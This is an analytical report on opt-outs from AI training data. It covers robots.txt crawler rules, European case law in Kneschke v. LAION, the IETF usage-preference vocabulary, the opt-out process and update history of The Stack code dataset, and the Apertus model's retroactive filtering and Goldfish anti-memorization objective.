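Another gap in rules that name crawlers is that they don't cover other software. In the smaller sample, about 538,000 of the 1.13 million images with usable robots.txt data came from hosts that bar GPTBot completely, but fewer than 19,000 came from hosts that bar all crawlers. People who use CommonPool have to download the images themselves, and by default their software does not identify itself as GPTBot or any other AI crawler. It can therefore fetch most of these images without breaking a rule in the file, even if the host barred GPTBot to prevent training.

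### What European law accepts as an opt-out

In *Kneschke v. LAION*, German courts have been working out which objections count as "machine-readable" under Article 4 of the Copyright Directive. In 2021 the non-profit LAION downloaded a picture that the photographer Robert Kneschke had put online through a stock agency. LAION checked whether the picture matched its description, then added the picture's web address and description to a dataset. The agency's terms of service and the site's source code contained a plain-language clause against automated programs, according to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*.

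The Regional Court of Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's claim in September 2024, but remarked in passing that plain language might be machine-readable. The Higher Regional Court was stricter when it dismissed his appeal in December 2025. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026), it held that a machine must be able to interpret the objection in an automated process, and that capturing the text is not enough. Lawenda notes that the court also called the issue disputed, described the requirement as open to any technology, and listed robots.txt and TDMRep among the forms under discussion. If the test depends on what machines can interpret, its result may change over time. A current language model could easily interpret the agency's clause, so the same words might count as a valid opt-out for a download in 2026 but not for one in 2021.

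The appeal court took a broader view of who may object, attributing the agency's reservation to Kneschke because the agency was a contractual licensee. A shop platform also has a contract with its customers, but the customers may not own the rights to the text and pictures they upload. Lawenda considers it legally unsettled whether a platform's default counts as the rightholder's decision.

Kneschke would have lost the appeal even with a valid opt-out. According to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*, the court also held that LAION could rely on the exception for scientific research, which has no opt-out. However, a company that later downloads the images through LAION's links makes its own copies and would presumably need its own exception.

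Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the Laion case on 3 September 2026. The presiding judge confirmed that the download was a reproduction and said that the court must refer open questions about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. Six days later, Preiss (2026) described the court as "poised" to make such a referral in *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform*. The decision is due on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

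Countries differ on what form a reservation of rights must take. Slovak law specifies none, while Polish law calls for a machine-readable format with metadata. In 2024 the District Court of Amsterdam found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers. If other courts follow, many existing opt-outs could fail. Of the sites in Lawenda's count that use crawler rules, between 20% and 42%, depending on the country, name only one company's crawlers. The European Commission opened a consultation on opt-out protocols in December 2025 but had not published a list of accepted ones by October 2026.

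### A vocabulary for uses instead of crawlers

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, is trying to give websites a common way to express preferences about AI. It set up a working group in January 2025 with a deadline of August that year, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. A final round of comments in September 2025 failed because of strong disagreements, and the group moved its deadline to August 2026. That date has also passed, and the September 2026 draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) still carries a notice that its contents do not reflect consensus.

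The draft defines three categories of use, and a site can allow or disallow each one or leave it unknown. "AI training" means using a page to change the parameters of a generative model. It excludes training a spam filter, although participants polled in April had favoured a broader definition. "AI use" means giving a generative model a page that the user did not supply directly, for example when a chatbot looks something up. The working group added this category only in September. "Search" covers services that link people to the original page, but not generated summaries.

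Under the IETF's proposed standard, a site could refuse training but allow search with "train-ai=n, search=y". With ordinary robots.txt rules, its owner has to guess from each crawler's name what the operator will do with the page. Content Signals already make a similar distinction, but the IETF's version would be a common standard that website owners could also attach to content by methods other than robots.txt.

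The vocabulary differs from ordinary robots.txt mainly by separating collecting a page from using it. Common Crawl had also drawn this distinction in its submission to the British government. A site could let Common Crawl collect its pages but refuse training by anyone who receives them from the archive. A provisional passage in the draft would also have developers pass the preferences on with the trained model.

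Keller and Thomson's draft vocabulary for expressing preferences does not establish who set a preference. They note that a preference in robots.txt only implies that a server is its source. If two preferences conflict, the stricter one normally applies, so a platform's default refusal could override an author's permission unless an agreement provides otherwise. The draft also lets recipients decide whether to follow a preference.

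In late October 2026, before the working group had finished, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI announced support for a separate proposal, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, written by Anthropic's Kevin Kelley. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, warns that much of the coverage left out how the proposal relates to the unfinished standards work. The proposal puts a shared token for a purpose, such as training, where robots.txt normally has a crawler's name, so one rule can reach every participating company. The scheme is voluntary, and OpenAI aims to implement it in the coming months, according to OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences*.

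The same rule will have somewhat different effects at different companies. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* that at Google the rule will also cover grounding, where the company's Gemini models use web pages to support their answers. An owner who objects only to training will therefore refuse grounding as well. Microsoft will stop treating two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as AI opt-outs on 1 March 2027, so sites that rely on them will have to switch. Some sites using NoArchive may never have meant to object to AI, because the tag is decades older than its use as an AI opt-out, as IPTC points out.

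### Should a platform refuse on its users' behalf?

A platform can argue that refusing by default protects people who would never change the setting. Lawenda's figures support this, since few owners turn on an opt-out themselves. A mistaken refusal is also easier to correct than a mistaken permission, because the owner can change the setting later and a trainer can then collect the page, whereas removing a page's influence from a trained model is difficult.

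But people who would have agreed are no more likely to find the setting than people who object. A shop owner who wants AI models to know about the shop's products, or to write better Slovak, but leaves the default in place appears in the data as someone who refused. Only about 1% of Shoptet shops carry a line that permits all uses, and 60% carry the refusal line, but neither figure measures how many owners would agree or object. Across a whole platform, the default could noticeably reduce the text available for training in a small language, though nobody has measured the effect.

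A missing opt-out signal is not evidence that the owner agrees to AI training. Refusing by default is the more cautious choice for owners, but it should not count as proof of what they want either.

Asking each site owner about AI crawlers would be better than relying on a platform's default. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked customers who add a new domain whether to block AI crawlers. A platform that did the same could record the answer, its date and who gave it, and let the owner change it later. Researchers could then count owners' decisions separately from defaults. This would still leave out a photographer whose picture appears on the site, so a preference about the picture would have to be stored in the image file. IPTC already has a metadata field for this purpose, but it works only if websites and dataset builders preserve it.

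### The side effect on archives

Publishers that want to keep their work out of AI training have started to block archives as well, a trend Euronews covered in May in *Why news publishers are blocking AI from accessing internet archives* (2026). Among the publishers that IPTC tracks, 11.4% block one of the Internet Archive's crawlers and 10.6% block another. These figures do not include the publishers' reasons, but a developer can use an archived copy to get around a block on the publisher's own site.

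Future readers also lose access. If a newspaper bars the Internet Archive and the archive complies, they cannot use it to check how the newspaper later changed a story. Blocks on Common Crawl also bias research that relies on its archive. In the random Slovak sample, opt-outs were about 1.4 percentage points more common than among the sites on Common Crawl's list.

Use-based preferences would make such blocks less necessary only if archives passed the preferences on and developers respected them. Working-group members have disagreed about how to treat archives. At the April 2026 meeting, some wanted text reassuring libraries and universities that they could continue their public-interest work, according to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026). Others objected that the group had no mandate to write such exceptions. The September draft has no category for archiving.

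## The Stack and opt-outs between dataset versions

Website owners can object to AI training in robots.txt, but programmers who publish code on GitHub have no widely used equivalent. They normally state their terms in a licence, and many popular licences are older than the AI models that write code. The Stack, a free collection of source code for training such models, gave them another way to object. Its makers promised to remove code at the owner's request from the next version.

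BigCode, a research collaboration led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, released The Stack in October 2022 and a second version in 2024. Hugging Face's own code team published the third version in July 2026.

### Licences first, then opt-outs

A GitHub repository holds a project's files and records their history. *The Stack* (Kocetkov, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how BigCode downloaded 137 million public repositories and kept only code under permissive licences, which let anyone copy, change and pass on the code with few conditions. BigCode left out code under copyleft licences, which require modified versions to carry the same licence, because supporters of those licences worry that AI models violate their terms. The team's software found no licence in more than 80% of the repositories. For 30 popular programming languages, the filter reduced 29 terabytes of code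 to about 3.

Many files exist in several repositories, and BigCode kept a file if at least one of those repositories had a permissive licence. This rule kept permissively licensed code copied into stricter projects, but it also let in restricted code wrongly copied into permissive ones.

BigCode let programmers opt out of The Stack even if their code had a permissive licence. It introduced the opt-out process and a lookup tool called "Am I in The Stack?" on 15 November 2022, about three weeks after the dataset's release, according to BigCode's *Milestones*. A programmer types in a GitHub username and sees which of that account's repositories are in the dataset. To opt out, the programmer posts a public request on GitHub from the same account, so BigCode can check who owns the repositories. The request can cover some or all of them. BigCode's *Datasets* says that BigCode will remove the code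 in the next version and store approved requests to keep it out of later ones.

Only the owner of a repository can opt it out, even if other people wrote some of the code. BigCode chose this rule to "mirror the original platform governance", according to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023). In the NixOS Discourse thread *Opt out of HuggingFace's "The Stack"*, a contributor to NixOS, an operating system developed by volunteers, asked someone with enough authority to opt out the whole organisation. Another contributor wanted the code to stay in because it would make AI models better at Nix. The organisation's decision will apply to all its contributors.

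The terms of use extend removal to copies that people have already downloaded. Users of the first two versions must share their email address and agree to update their copy to the most recent usable version. For v1, anyone who hosts a copy must also impose the same terms on others. Unlike Common Crawl, BigCode therefore has a list of recipients it can notify, but it cannot inspect their copies.

### Promised and actual updates

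BigCode planned to update the dataset every three months, though it warned that the schedule might change with the volume of requests. If it could no longer maintain the dataset, it planned to stop distributing it in its current form and to restrict the terms further, including for training new models. The changelogs show how this went:

| Version | Opt-outs applied | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
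| v1.0 | None | First release, October 2022 |
| v1.1 | Up to 15 November 2022 | Dropped three copyleft licences included by mistake |
| v1.2 | Up to 9 February 2023 | Dropped some malicious files |
| v2.0.1 | Before 20 October 2023 | None listed |
| v2.1.0 | Before 9 April 2024 | Dropped private and unreachable repositories |
| v1.3 | Before 29 July 2026 | Dropped repositories of accounts no longer on GitHub |
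| v3.0 | Before release, no date given | New crawl of GitHub |

A mirrored copy of Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for The Stack* lists v1.3 but does not give the number of repositories removed. Almost three and a half years of requests separate v1.3 from v1.2, and BigCode's original schedule called for 13 updates in between. BigCode had moved on to v2 by then, but people kept using v1. In late July 2026, Hugging Face reported 20,100 downloads in a month for the deduplicated edition, which BigCode recommends for training and whose latest version was still v1.2. BigCode had said it would withdraw the dataset if it could not maintain it, but it neither kept to its schedule nor withdrew the dataset.

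BigCode trained its own models on versions that were current at the time. *StarCoder* (2023) describes a model trained on v1.2, and BigCode's *The Stack v2* states that StarCoder2 used v2.0.1. The dataset card gives 20 October 2023 as the opt-out cut-off for StarCoder2, but Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* that they announced the training run in advance and gave developers until 20 November. The November date is more likely because it is the deadline developers were given. If the card is right, BigCode missed a month of requests.

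Forty-four people had opted out when BigCode prepared the data for StarCoder, according to The Turing Way, a handbook for open research. For StarCoder2, Lozhkov and colleagues removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organisations who had opted out. These contained 22,066 files, or roughly 0.003% of the 654 million scanned for malware.

The number of requests then grew quickly. A commenter in Hugging Face's *Opt-out form*, a public discussion of the dataset, counted more than 1,700 on GitHub. A developer in valknight's *Legal issue(s)* mentions a later request numbered 1946. GitHub numbers every post in sequence, including duplicates, so the list had at most 1,946 requests at the time. That is very few compared with the 104 million repositories in v2, though most owners have probably never heard of the lookup tool.

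BigCode has not published a count of the requests it acted on after StarCoder2. A critic who posts as scy found that 99.8% of the requests were still marked as open, some of them from March 2023. BigCode may have removed the code without closing the requests. A complaint by another developer, arborelia, in *Legal issue(s)* offers some evidence for this, because arborelia reported that the lookup tool showed their code as removed from v2.1. The requests and the dataset are both public, so an outsider could settle the question by checking whether the repositories named in old requests are in the latest version.

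### Code without a licence in v2

For v2, BigCode took the code from Software Heritage's archive and relaxed its licence rule to include files for which its software found no licence. Lozhkov and colleagues continued to exclude copyleft code, partly because they were unsure how its authors felt about AI training. They also excluded code under commercial licences because its authors did not intend commercial use. They gave no comparable reason for including unlicensed code.

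This rule treats authors inconsistently. Someone who publishes code without a licence keeps all rights under copyright law, so they have given less permission than someone who chose a copyleft licence. Yet v2 automatically excluded copyleft code, while people who published without a licence had to find out about the dataset and opt out.

Earlier experiments suggest why BigCode might have wanted more code. Kocetkov and colleagues trained small models on Python files and tested them on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With 100 attempts per problem, the model trained on code under all licences solved 45.5%, compared with 36.0% for the model trained only on permissive code. The larger set included copyleft as well as unlicensed code, so the experiment does not isolate the value of unlicensed code. Permissive code alone was still enough to train a model that matched one of similar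 size from OpenAI's Codex family, so the team could build a competitive small model without relaxing the permissive-only rule.

Several developers objected. Valknight, who had published a website's code on GitHub without a licence, demanded that Hugging Face stop distributing v2 until it had removed the code. A Hugging Face employee replied with a link to the opt-out form, which affects only the next version. Arborelia complained that Hugging Face was still distributing v2.0.1 after releasing v2.1, and that BigCode had not retrained StarCoder2 on the newer version even though users had to update. The terms require users to update their copy of the dataset but do not cover retraining, so removing code from an existing model is a separate problem.

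Another complaint, in Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)*, is about the code that does have a licence. Most permissive licences require anyone who passes on the code to name its authors and include the licence text. BigCode records where each file came from and leaves users to comply with the licences. The Turing Way's case study, which draws on the governance card, says that BigCode chose only licences without an attribution clause, but the dataset's terms of use tell users to follow attribution clauses "when relevant".

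Compliance is also difficult because a file's recorded source is often not where the file first appeared. Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, compared v2 with World of Code, a research database that tracks the history of nearly all public code. Of the 583 million distinct files they examined, 15.5% existed in more than one project. For about two thirds of these shared files, the project recorded in v2 was not the one with the earliest copy.

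A different source does no harm if both projects have the same licence, and most did. But about 2.9 million files, or 0.5% of the total, first appeared in a project with a restrictive licence, although v2 listed them as permissive or unlicensed. This is an estimate of the risk, not a count of violations, because Jahanshahi and Mockus used each project's overall licence, and individual files can have their own.

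### What v3 adds to the record

Hugging Face's crawler finished collecting v3 on 7 August 2025. *The Stack v3* describes a full corpus of 43.9 billion file entries from 224 million repositories. For 28.3 billion of these entries, the corpus lists the file but leaves out its text, for example because it is an image or too large. Each repository's entry names the exact commit, or saved state of the project, that the crawler copied. Each file has its own record of the licences that software detected. Like v2, the dataset includes unlicensed files.

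A smaller edition for training covers 173 million repositories. Hugging Face used software to remove near-duplicates and low-quality files from this edition and to replace the email addresses, names, passwords and access keys the software detected. Hugging Face did not redact these details in the full corpus. It warns that the corpus may contain personal data and working credentials, and makes users responsible for removing them.

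Researchers may need the raw files to build better filters or to check what the redaction software missed. But Hugging Face published the corpus almost a year after the crawl, so it could still contain a private phone number that a programmer deleted from a GitHub project in September 2025. Updates to v1 and v2 dropped repositories that were no longer available on GitHub, but the documentation for v3 describes no such check. It would be safer to give the raw files only to researchers who apply for access, and let everyone else use the redacted edition.

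### One developer opts out

Suppose a developer publishes a parser, a program that breaks text into its parts, under the permissive MIT licence. Some people fork the repository, which copies all of it to another account, and others copy only the parser's file. The developer then opts out.

| Copy of the parser | What v3 records | After the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own repository | Owner, commit and licence | Removed in the next release |
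| A fork with 12 stars (users' bookmarks) | Same content identifier, and the name of the original repository | Stays |
| A fork with 2 stars | Nothing, because the crawler skipped forks with fewer than 5 stars | Never included |
| An unchanged copy in another project | Same content identifier | Stays |
| A slightly edited copy in a third project | Different content identifier, same duplicate cluster | Stays |

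Anyone with the full corpus can find all the copies in it. Every distinct file has a content identifier, which is a digest of its text, and a list of all the repositories that contain exactly that text. Looking up the parser's identifier gives both the larger fork and the unchanged copy.

The edited copy has a different identifier, but v3 also groups near-duplicates into numbered clusters. Hugging Face's software breaks each file into overlapping runs of five tokens, then estimates what share of all the distinct runs in two files appear in both. The files count as near-duplicates if the share is at least 0.7. If the parser has 1,000 distinct runs, and the edited copy keeps 850 of them and adds 150 new ones, the share is 850 divided by 1,150, or 0.74, so both files go into the same cluster.

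Hugging Face has this information, but in its documentation it promises only to remove "repositories that opted out" before each patch release and does not mention copies in other people's repositories. *StarCoder* acknowledged in 2023 that permissively licensed code can spread to other repositories and that these copies are hard to eliminate. The parser's text would therefore stay in the full corpus, where the entries for the other repositories still refer to it.

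For the training edition, Hugging Face keeps one file from each cluster, preferring the repository with the most stars, so the effect of the opt-out depends on which copy it kept. If it kept the developer's copy, the opt-out removes the parser for now, but a new selection from the remaining copies could bring it back under someone else's name. If it kept a copy from a more popular project, the parser stays in the training edition despite the opt-out. The lookup tool would not show the developer that copy, because it searches by username.

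If Hugging Face automatically removed every matching file, anyone could delete a popular library from the whole dataset by copying it into their own repository and opting out. The owner of a fork may also want the code to stay in, and the MIT licence allows them to pass it on. To decide whose wishes to follow, Hugging Face would need to know who published the code first, but v3 does not include the projects' histories. World of Code could help identify the first publisher, though the earliest copy on record is not always the author's.

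The case for removing exact copies is much stronger for unlicensed code, because the person who copied it usually had no permission to pass it on. For permissively licensed code, the lookup tool could at least show developers which other repositories contain their files, so they could ask the owners of those repositories to opt out as well.

### Copies that nobody updates

Even a complete removal from the official dataset would leave other copies in use. The Common Pile project, for example, hosts *stackv2*, a dataset derived from v2. As of September 2025, its documents had not changed for about ten months, according to its file list, so opting out during those months would have had no effect there. Companies such as Nvidia and JetBrains have also trained models on earlier versions, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*.

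The design of v2 offered some protection. BigCode distributed only a list of file identifiers, and users had to get the text from Software Heritage, which requires an agreement for bulk downloads. If Software Heritage removed a file from its archive, users could no longer download it using the list.

Hugging Face gave up this protection in v3 by including the text. Users can start training as soon as the download finishes, but each download is now a complete copy that works without further contact with Hugging Face. The v3 documentation does not require users to update their copies, and the dataset's licence only requires them to credit the source and respect the original licences. At least one other account on Hugging Face has uploaded its own copy of the training edition. That copy reproduces Hugging Face's opt-out instructions, but its files will change only if the uploader replaces them.

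### Is an open dataset with opt-outs better than a secret one?

The maintainers point out that programmers have even less control elsewhere. Lozhkov and colleagues note that the developers of Code Llama, Mistral and DeepSeekCoder released their models but not their training data, so programmers can't check whether it includes their code. In the *Opt-out form* discussion, the Hugging Face user clem called The Stack "more transparent, open & consensual" than the usual practice of secretly scraping GitHub.

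A developer in the same discussion called this a false dichotomy, because BigCode could have asked for permission. Others have made the same point on the opt-out form. Li (2023), a member of the BigCode team, listed some of the feedback in a talk: the dataset should be opt-in, it is unfair to use code without paying for it, and some of the code contains personal information. Another participant in the discussion thought The Stack was much better than what companies do in private, but doubted that it was consensual, since people writing a licence 20 years ago could not have had today's AI models in mind.

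The comparison with secret datasets is fair. Arborelia could show that an old version still contained their code only because BigCode had built a tool for checking, and users of a closed model have no such evidence. But openness also makes it harder for people to withdraw, because Hugging Face cannot recall the copies it has given away, whereas a company with one private dataset can delete a file from it completely. Other developers' secrecy does not excuse the long wait for v1.3 either, because publishing a smaller version every few months does not require a new crawl.

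Asking the owners of more than 100 million repositories for permission would probably produce few answers and a much smaller dataset. The developer who objected to clem's argument also suggested a file like robots.txt for code repositories, and clem welcomed the idea and asked whether anyone would lead the work. Such a file would partly solve the problem with forks, because a fork copies everything in a repository and would include the author's preference unless the new owner deleted the file. It would not help when someone copies a single file into another project, unless the author had also written the preference in the code itself.

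## Apertus and applying later opt-outs to older web data

Common Crawl has left objecting publishers' old pages in its archive, and opt-outs from The Stack take effect only in the next version. Developers who download such data can still apply the objections themselves. Before training, they can check whether each site now bars AI crawlers and, if it does, remove its older pages too. This is called retroactive filtering. The developers of Apertus, a Swiss language model, did this for web pages going back to 2013.

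Apertus comes from the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and from CSCS, the Swiss national supercomputing centre. The first version, from 2025, has two models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained both on about 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. It published the weights and the scripts for rebuilding the training data, so outsiders can inspect how it filtered the data.

### How the filter works

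In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2026) ranked websites by how much text they supply to FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, FineWeb-2. They took the top million English sites and the top million sites in other languages, and collected the January 2025 robots.txt file of each site still online. They then searched these files for rules against all crawlers or against the AI crawlers of 11 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Common Crawl. If a site barred at least one of these crawlers, they removed its text from every crawl between 2013 and 2024.

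If a newspaper barred only GPTBot, the Apertus team treated that as a refusal of all AI training. This is a generous reading, because the newspaper had said nothing about Swiss universities, and the Amsterdam court that rejected a partial block in 2024 might not have accepted this one as a valid opt-out.

In other respects the filter favours the trainer. The team kept a site's text if it could not find a robots.txt file, including when the site had gone offline. The filter would remove the crème brûlée recipe that Common Crawl collected in 2021 if its site barred GPTBot in January 2025, but would keep it if the site had closed by then. Former owners of closed sites would find it hard to object because they no longer have a file to edit. The filter also missed objections made in other ways, such as through TDMRep or in a letter to Common Crawl, and the robots.txt files it relied on may not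 express the author's wishes.

The team's software then replaced email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers with markers. It did not search for names, phone numbers or street addresses, and it skipped code and mathematics, where many harmless strings look like personal data. For nine languages, the team also trained classifiers to recognise toxic text, such as racist or violent content, and dropped the worst-scoring 5% of documents in each language. It exempted some datasets, including FineWeb-Edu, because it considered their selection of educational pages strict enough.

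Programmers got less protection than website owners. Much of the code used to train Apertus came from StarCoderData, which is based on version 1.2 of The Stack. Hernández-Cano and colleagues do not describe checking for opt-outs made after that version's cut-off in early 2023.

### How much text the filter removed

The English data lost about twice as large a share of its tokens as the multilingual data:

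| Dataset | Language | Before | After | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | English | 4.9 trillion tokens | 4.5 trillion | About 8% |
| FineWeb-2 | All others | 47 trillion tokens | 45 trillion | About 4% |

The losses in the multilingual data were mainly in widely used European languages, though Hernández-Cano and colleagues give no figures for individual languages. Some specialised collections lost more. The filter removed 13.5% of the documents in MegaMath-Web, a collection of mathematical web pages.

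The team also checked which crawlers the sites behind the removed documents had barred. In English, 82% of the removed documents came from sites that barred GPTBot and 64% from sites that barred CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler. The count covers about 2.2 million documents, far too few for an 8% loss, so it is probably a sample. If it is representative, about a third of the removed documents came from sites that still allowed CCBot. Common Crawl would keep collecting those pages, and a trainer who relied on CCBot to respect opt-outs would keep using them.

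### What honouring opt-outs costs in model quality

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured how much worse a model becomes when its trainer respects robots.txt. All seven authors also worked on Apertus. They trained one model on the full FineWeb-Edu and another on a version without the sites that had opted out by January 2025. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens.

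On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on the full data averaged 42.5% and the filtered one 42.8%. The filtered model's lead came entirely from one test, WinoGrande, and on the other nine it trailed by an average of 0.3 points. Either way, the difference is too small to matter. The researchers then removed data from another 1,158 news publishers, about 4% of the remaining tokens, and the average was 42.6%.

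The filtered model did worse on questions about facts from tables and lists, and on questions written to mislead it with false statements. To look for losses in specialist fields, the researchers took models trained only on filtered data and added back news, medical or scientific sites for the last part of training. Only the medical sites, which include WebMD and the journal publisher BioMed Central, made a consistent difference. In a run of 1.7 trillion tokens, adding them back raised the score on a test of biomedical research questions from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a test of health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. In the shorter run of 100 billion tokens, the biomedical score fell slightly and the health and science score rose by only 0.6 points. These results suggest that filtering out medical sites weakens a model's medical knowledge, but the evidence is limited.

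Excluding news sites may have so little effect because other sites copy their articles. Fan and colleagues looked for documents that share a run of 50 tokens with a New York Times article. Filtering reduced the share of such documents only from 0.354% to 0.267%. Some of the remaining matches are legitimate quotations, but many are republished articles on sites that do not block crawlers. Trainers can therefore honour opt-outs with little loss of performance partly because the filter leaves much of the publishers' work in the data.

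Models of this size are also a weak test. Both scored 32% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, where guessing would give 25%. A larger model learns more from rare documents, so it might lose more when they are missing. Nobody has trained a second 70-billion-parameter Apertus on unfiltered data for comparison.

Filtering data by licence lowered test scores more than following robots.txt did. After the main training, developers fine-tune a model on examples of good answers, and the Apertus team tested dropping example datasets with restrictive or unclear licences. The 8-billion-parameter model's average over 13 tests fell from 0.466 to 0.435. Almost all of the drop came from two versions of MMLU, and by far the largest fall was on the stricter version, which accepts answers only in a fixed format. The drop may therefore reflect less training on that format as well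 as lost knowledge.

### The Goldfish objective

Because copies survive the filter, the team also tried to stop the model from repeating its training text word for word. In ordinary training, software measures how well the model predicts each token from the tokens before it, then adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize!*, proposed leaving some tokens out of this measurement. The quantity to minimise, called the loss, becomes:

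L(θ) = −(1/|G|) · Σₜ Gₜ · log P_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here θ is the model's weights, xₜ is the token at position t, and P_θ is the probability the model gives that token given the earlier ones. Gₜ is 1 if the token counts toward the loss and 0 if the software leaves it out, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. If every Gₜ is 1, this is the ordinary loss. The model still uses the omitted tokens as context for predicting later ones, but it isn't trained to predict them.

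A model reciting a passage has to predict each token that training left out, and a wrong prediction usually leads it away from the original. Hans and colleagues illustrate the effect with a simple calculation, which also works with Apertus's settings. Suppose a model has memorised a 500-token passage and predicts each token correctly with a probability of 0.999. It will recite the whole passage 61% of the time. If training left out ten of the tokens and the model predicts each of those correctly half the time, the chance falls to 0.06%.

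The gaps must be in the same places whenever the passage appears, because if the software chose them at random, the model would learn from the second copy what it had missed in the first. The software therefore computes a number, or hash, from the tokens just before each position and leaves out the next token if the number is below a threshold. The Apertus team used the preceding 50 tokens and left out one token in 50, or about 0.3 trillion in total. Hans and colleagues had left out one in three or four in their main experiments.

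To measure the effect, the Apertus team put passages from old books into the training data up to 128 times. It then gave the model the beginning of each passage and compared the next 500 tokens with the original. The measure, Rouge-L, is based on the longest sequence of tokens that two texts share in the same order, not necessarily next to each other. It runs from 0 to 1, and unrelated passages from these books score about 0.18. The team had earlier run the same kind of test on smaller models, with and without the Goldfish objective. These are the scores after 128 repetitions, with a 50-token opening:

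| Model | Training text | Ordinary objective | Goldfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-type, 1 billion parameters | 83 billion tokens | 0.75 | 0.29 |
| Llama-type, 8 billion parameters | 83 billion tokens | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| Apertus, 8 billion parameters | 15 trillion tokens | Not tested | 0.17 |
| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 15 trillion tokens | Not tested | 0.17 |

The smaller models give the best evidence that the objective works, because they differed only in the objective. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports the same contrast and no loss of quality on standard tests. Apertus's scores are even lower, but the objective may not be the only reason. The book passages were mixed into about 180 times as much text, which would make them harder to memorise with any objective. *Democratizing AI* (2025) found that the objective also greatly reduced recall in models with 70 billion and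 405 billion parameters, though those experiments left out half of the tokens.

The method is known to work less well on texts that exist in slightly different versions. An extra line break changes the hash for the next 50 positions, so the gaps in one copy no longer match those in another. Of 10,672 book passages, Apertus reproduced 22 with a score of at least 0.7, all from works that appear widely on the web, such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. News stories that many sites republish with different formatting could have the same problem.

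The developers have since overstated what the method does. According to the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers version 1.5, the method "disables verbatim memorization" of sequences longer than 50 tokens. But the gaps come once every 50 tokens only on average. If they fall more or less at random, about 13% of 100-token stretches have none. The 22 recited passages also contradict the claim, at least for the first version.

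### Why less recall is not removal

The Goldfish objective makes long quotations unlikely, but the model still trains on 98% of the tokens. It can learn the facts in an article, summarise its argument and imitate its style. The objective may satisfy a publisher that objects to copying, but it barely helps one that did not want its journalism used at all.

The objective is even less useful for personal data, which is usually short. A name with a phone number might take up 20 tokens, and there is about a two in three chance that the objective leaves out none of them. The earlier filter did not catch names or phone numbers, so a contact detail that appears on many pages could end up in the model intact.

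Traces of the training text also remain detectable. Hans and colleagues ran membership inference tests on models trained with and without the Goldfish objective, allowing one false alarm per thousand texts. One test identified over 95% of the training texts in the ordinary model, but fewer than 10% when training left out one token in three or four. A more sensitive test, which also uses how well the text compresses, still identified more than 60%. Apertus left out far fewer tokens, so its training texts may be easier to detect. That would be bad for someone who wants their data gone, but it would help an author who wants to prove that the developers used their work.

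### Removal requests after release

People who find their personal data in Apertus can write to the developers, who planned to respond by filtering the model's output. In the usage policy, quoted in a thread called *Apertus* on the Open Source Initiative's forum, the Swiss National AI Institute promises to "regularly provide a file with hash values" for users to apply. The model card, Swiss AI's *Apertus*, adds that the filter will reflect deletion requests under data protection law and advises users to download it every six months.

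In July 2026 the same card still read "Currently no output filter is provided." At the end of August, the same sentence was in a copy of Swiss AI's card on the website of Friendli AI, a company that runs models for customers. The developers' public summary for version 1.5 describes several safeguards but does not mention an output filter. It is unclear whether one has appeared since.

The policy does not explain in detail how the filter would work. Presumably the developers would hash each name or number someone wants removed, and the user's software would hash pieces of the model's output and block any that match. The developers could then distribute the list without including the names and numbers in plain text. But there are so few possible phone numbers that, with a simple hash, anyone could try them all and recover the ones on the list. The filter would also miss different spellings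 of a name, and blocking a name would affect everyone who shares it.

The larger problem is that the filter would depend on users. Anyone can run the model without it, and even a user who follows the advice could apply a deletion request up to six months late. A participant in the forum thread also pointed out that people who get the model from someone else under its open-source licence do not have to accept the usage policy. The filter would not cover copyright, for which the card gives only a contact address. Hernández-Cano and colleagues themselves criticise output filters because they leave the memorised information in the weights.

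A filter would still be useful to a company that runs Apertus for many customers and wants to honour deletion requests. It would be much cheaper than retraining, and one update would protect people's data from all users of the company's service. But the developers advertised the filter when they released the first version, and people who asked for deletion in the following months had to rely on a filter that did not yet exist.

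### Version 1.5 and the January 2025 list

CSCS (2026) announced Apertus 1.5 on 24 July. The new version can also process images and sound, and its text data has grown to 17 trillion tokens, with material from as late as 28 April 2026. The developers used the same opt-out list as before, which the Swiss National AI Institute discloses, so the data is up to 15 months newer than the list.

What happens to a site depends on when it objected and which crawler it barred:

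| Site | Effect on version 1.5 |
|---|---|
| Barred GPTBot in 2024 and was on the team's lists | The filter removes its text from all crawls |
| Barred only GPTBot in March 2025 | Its old pages can stay, and Common Crawl can supply new ones |
| Barred CCBot in March 2025 | Its old pages can stay, but Common Crawl collects no new ones |
| Was too small for the lists of a million sites | Its text can stay, whatever its robots.txt file contains |

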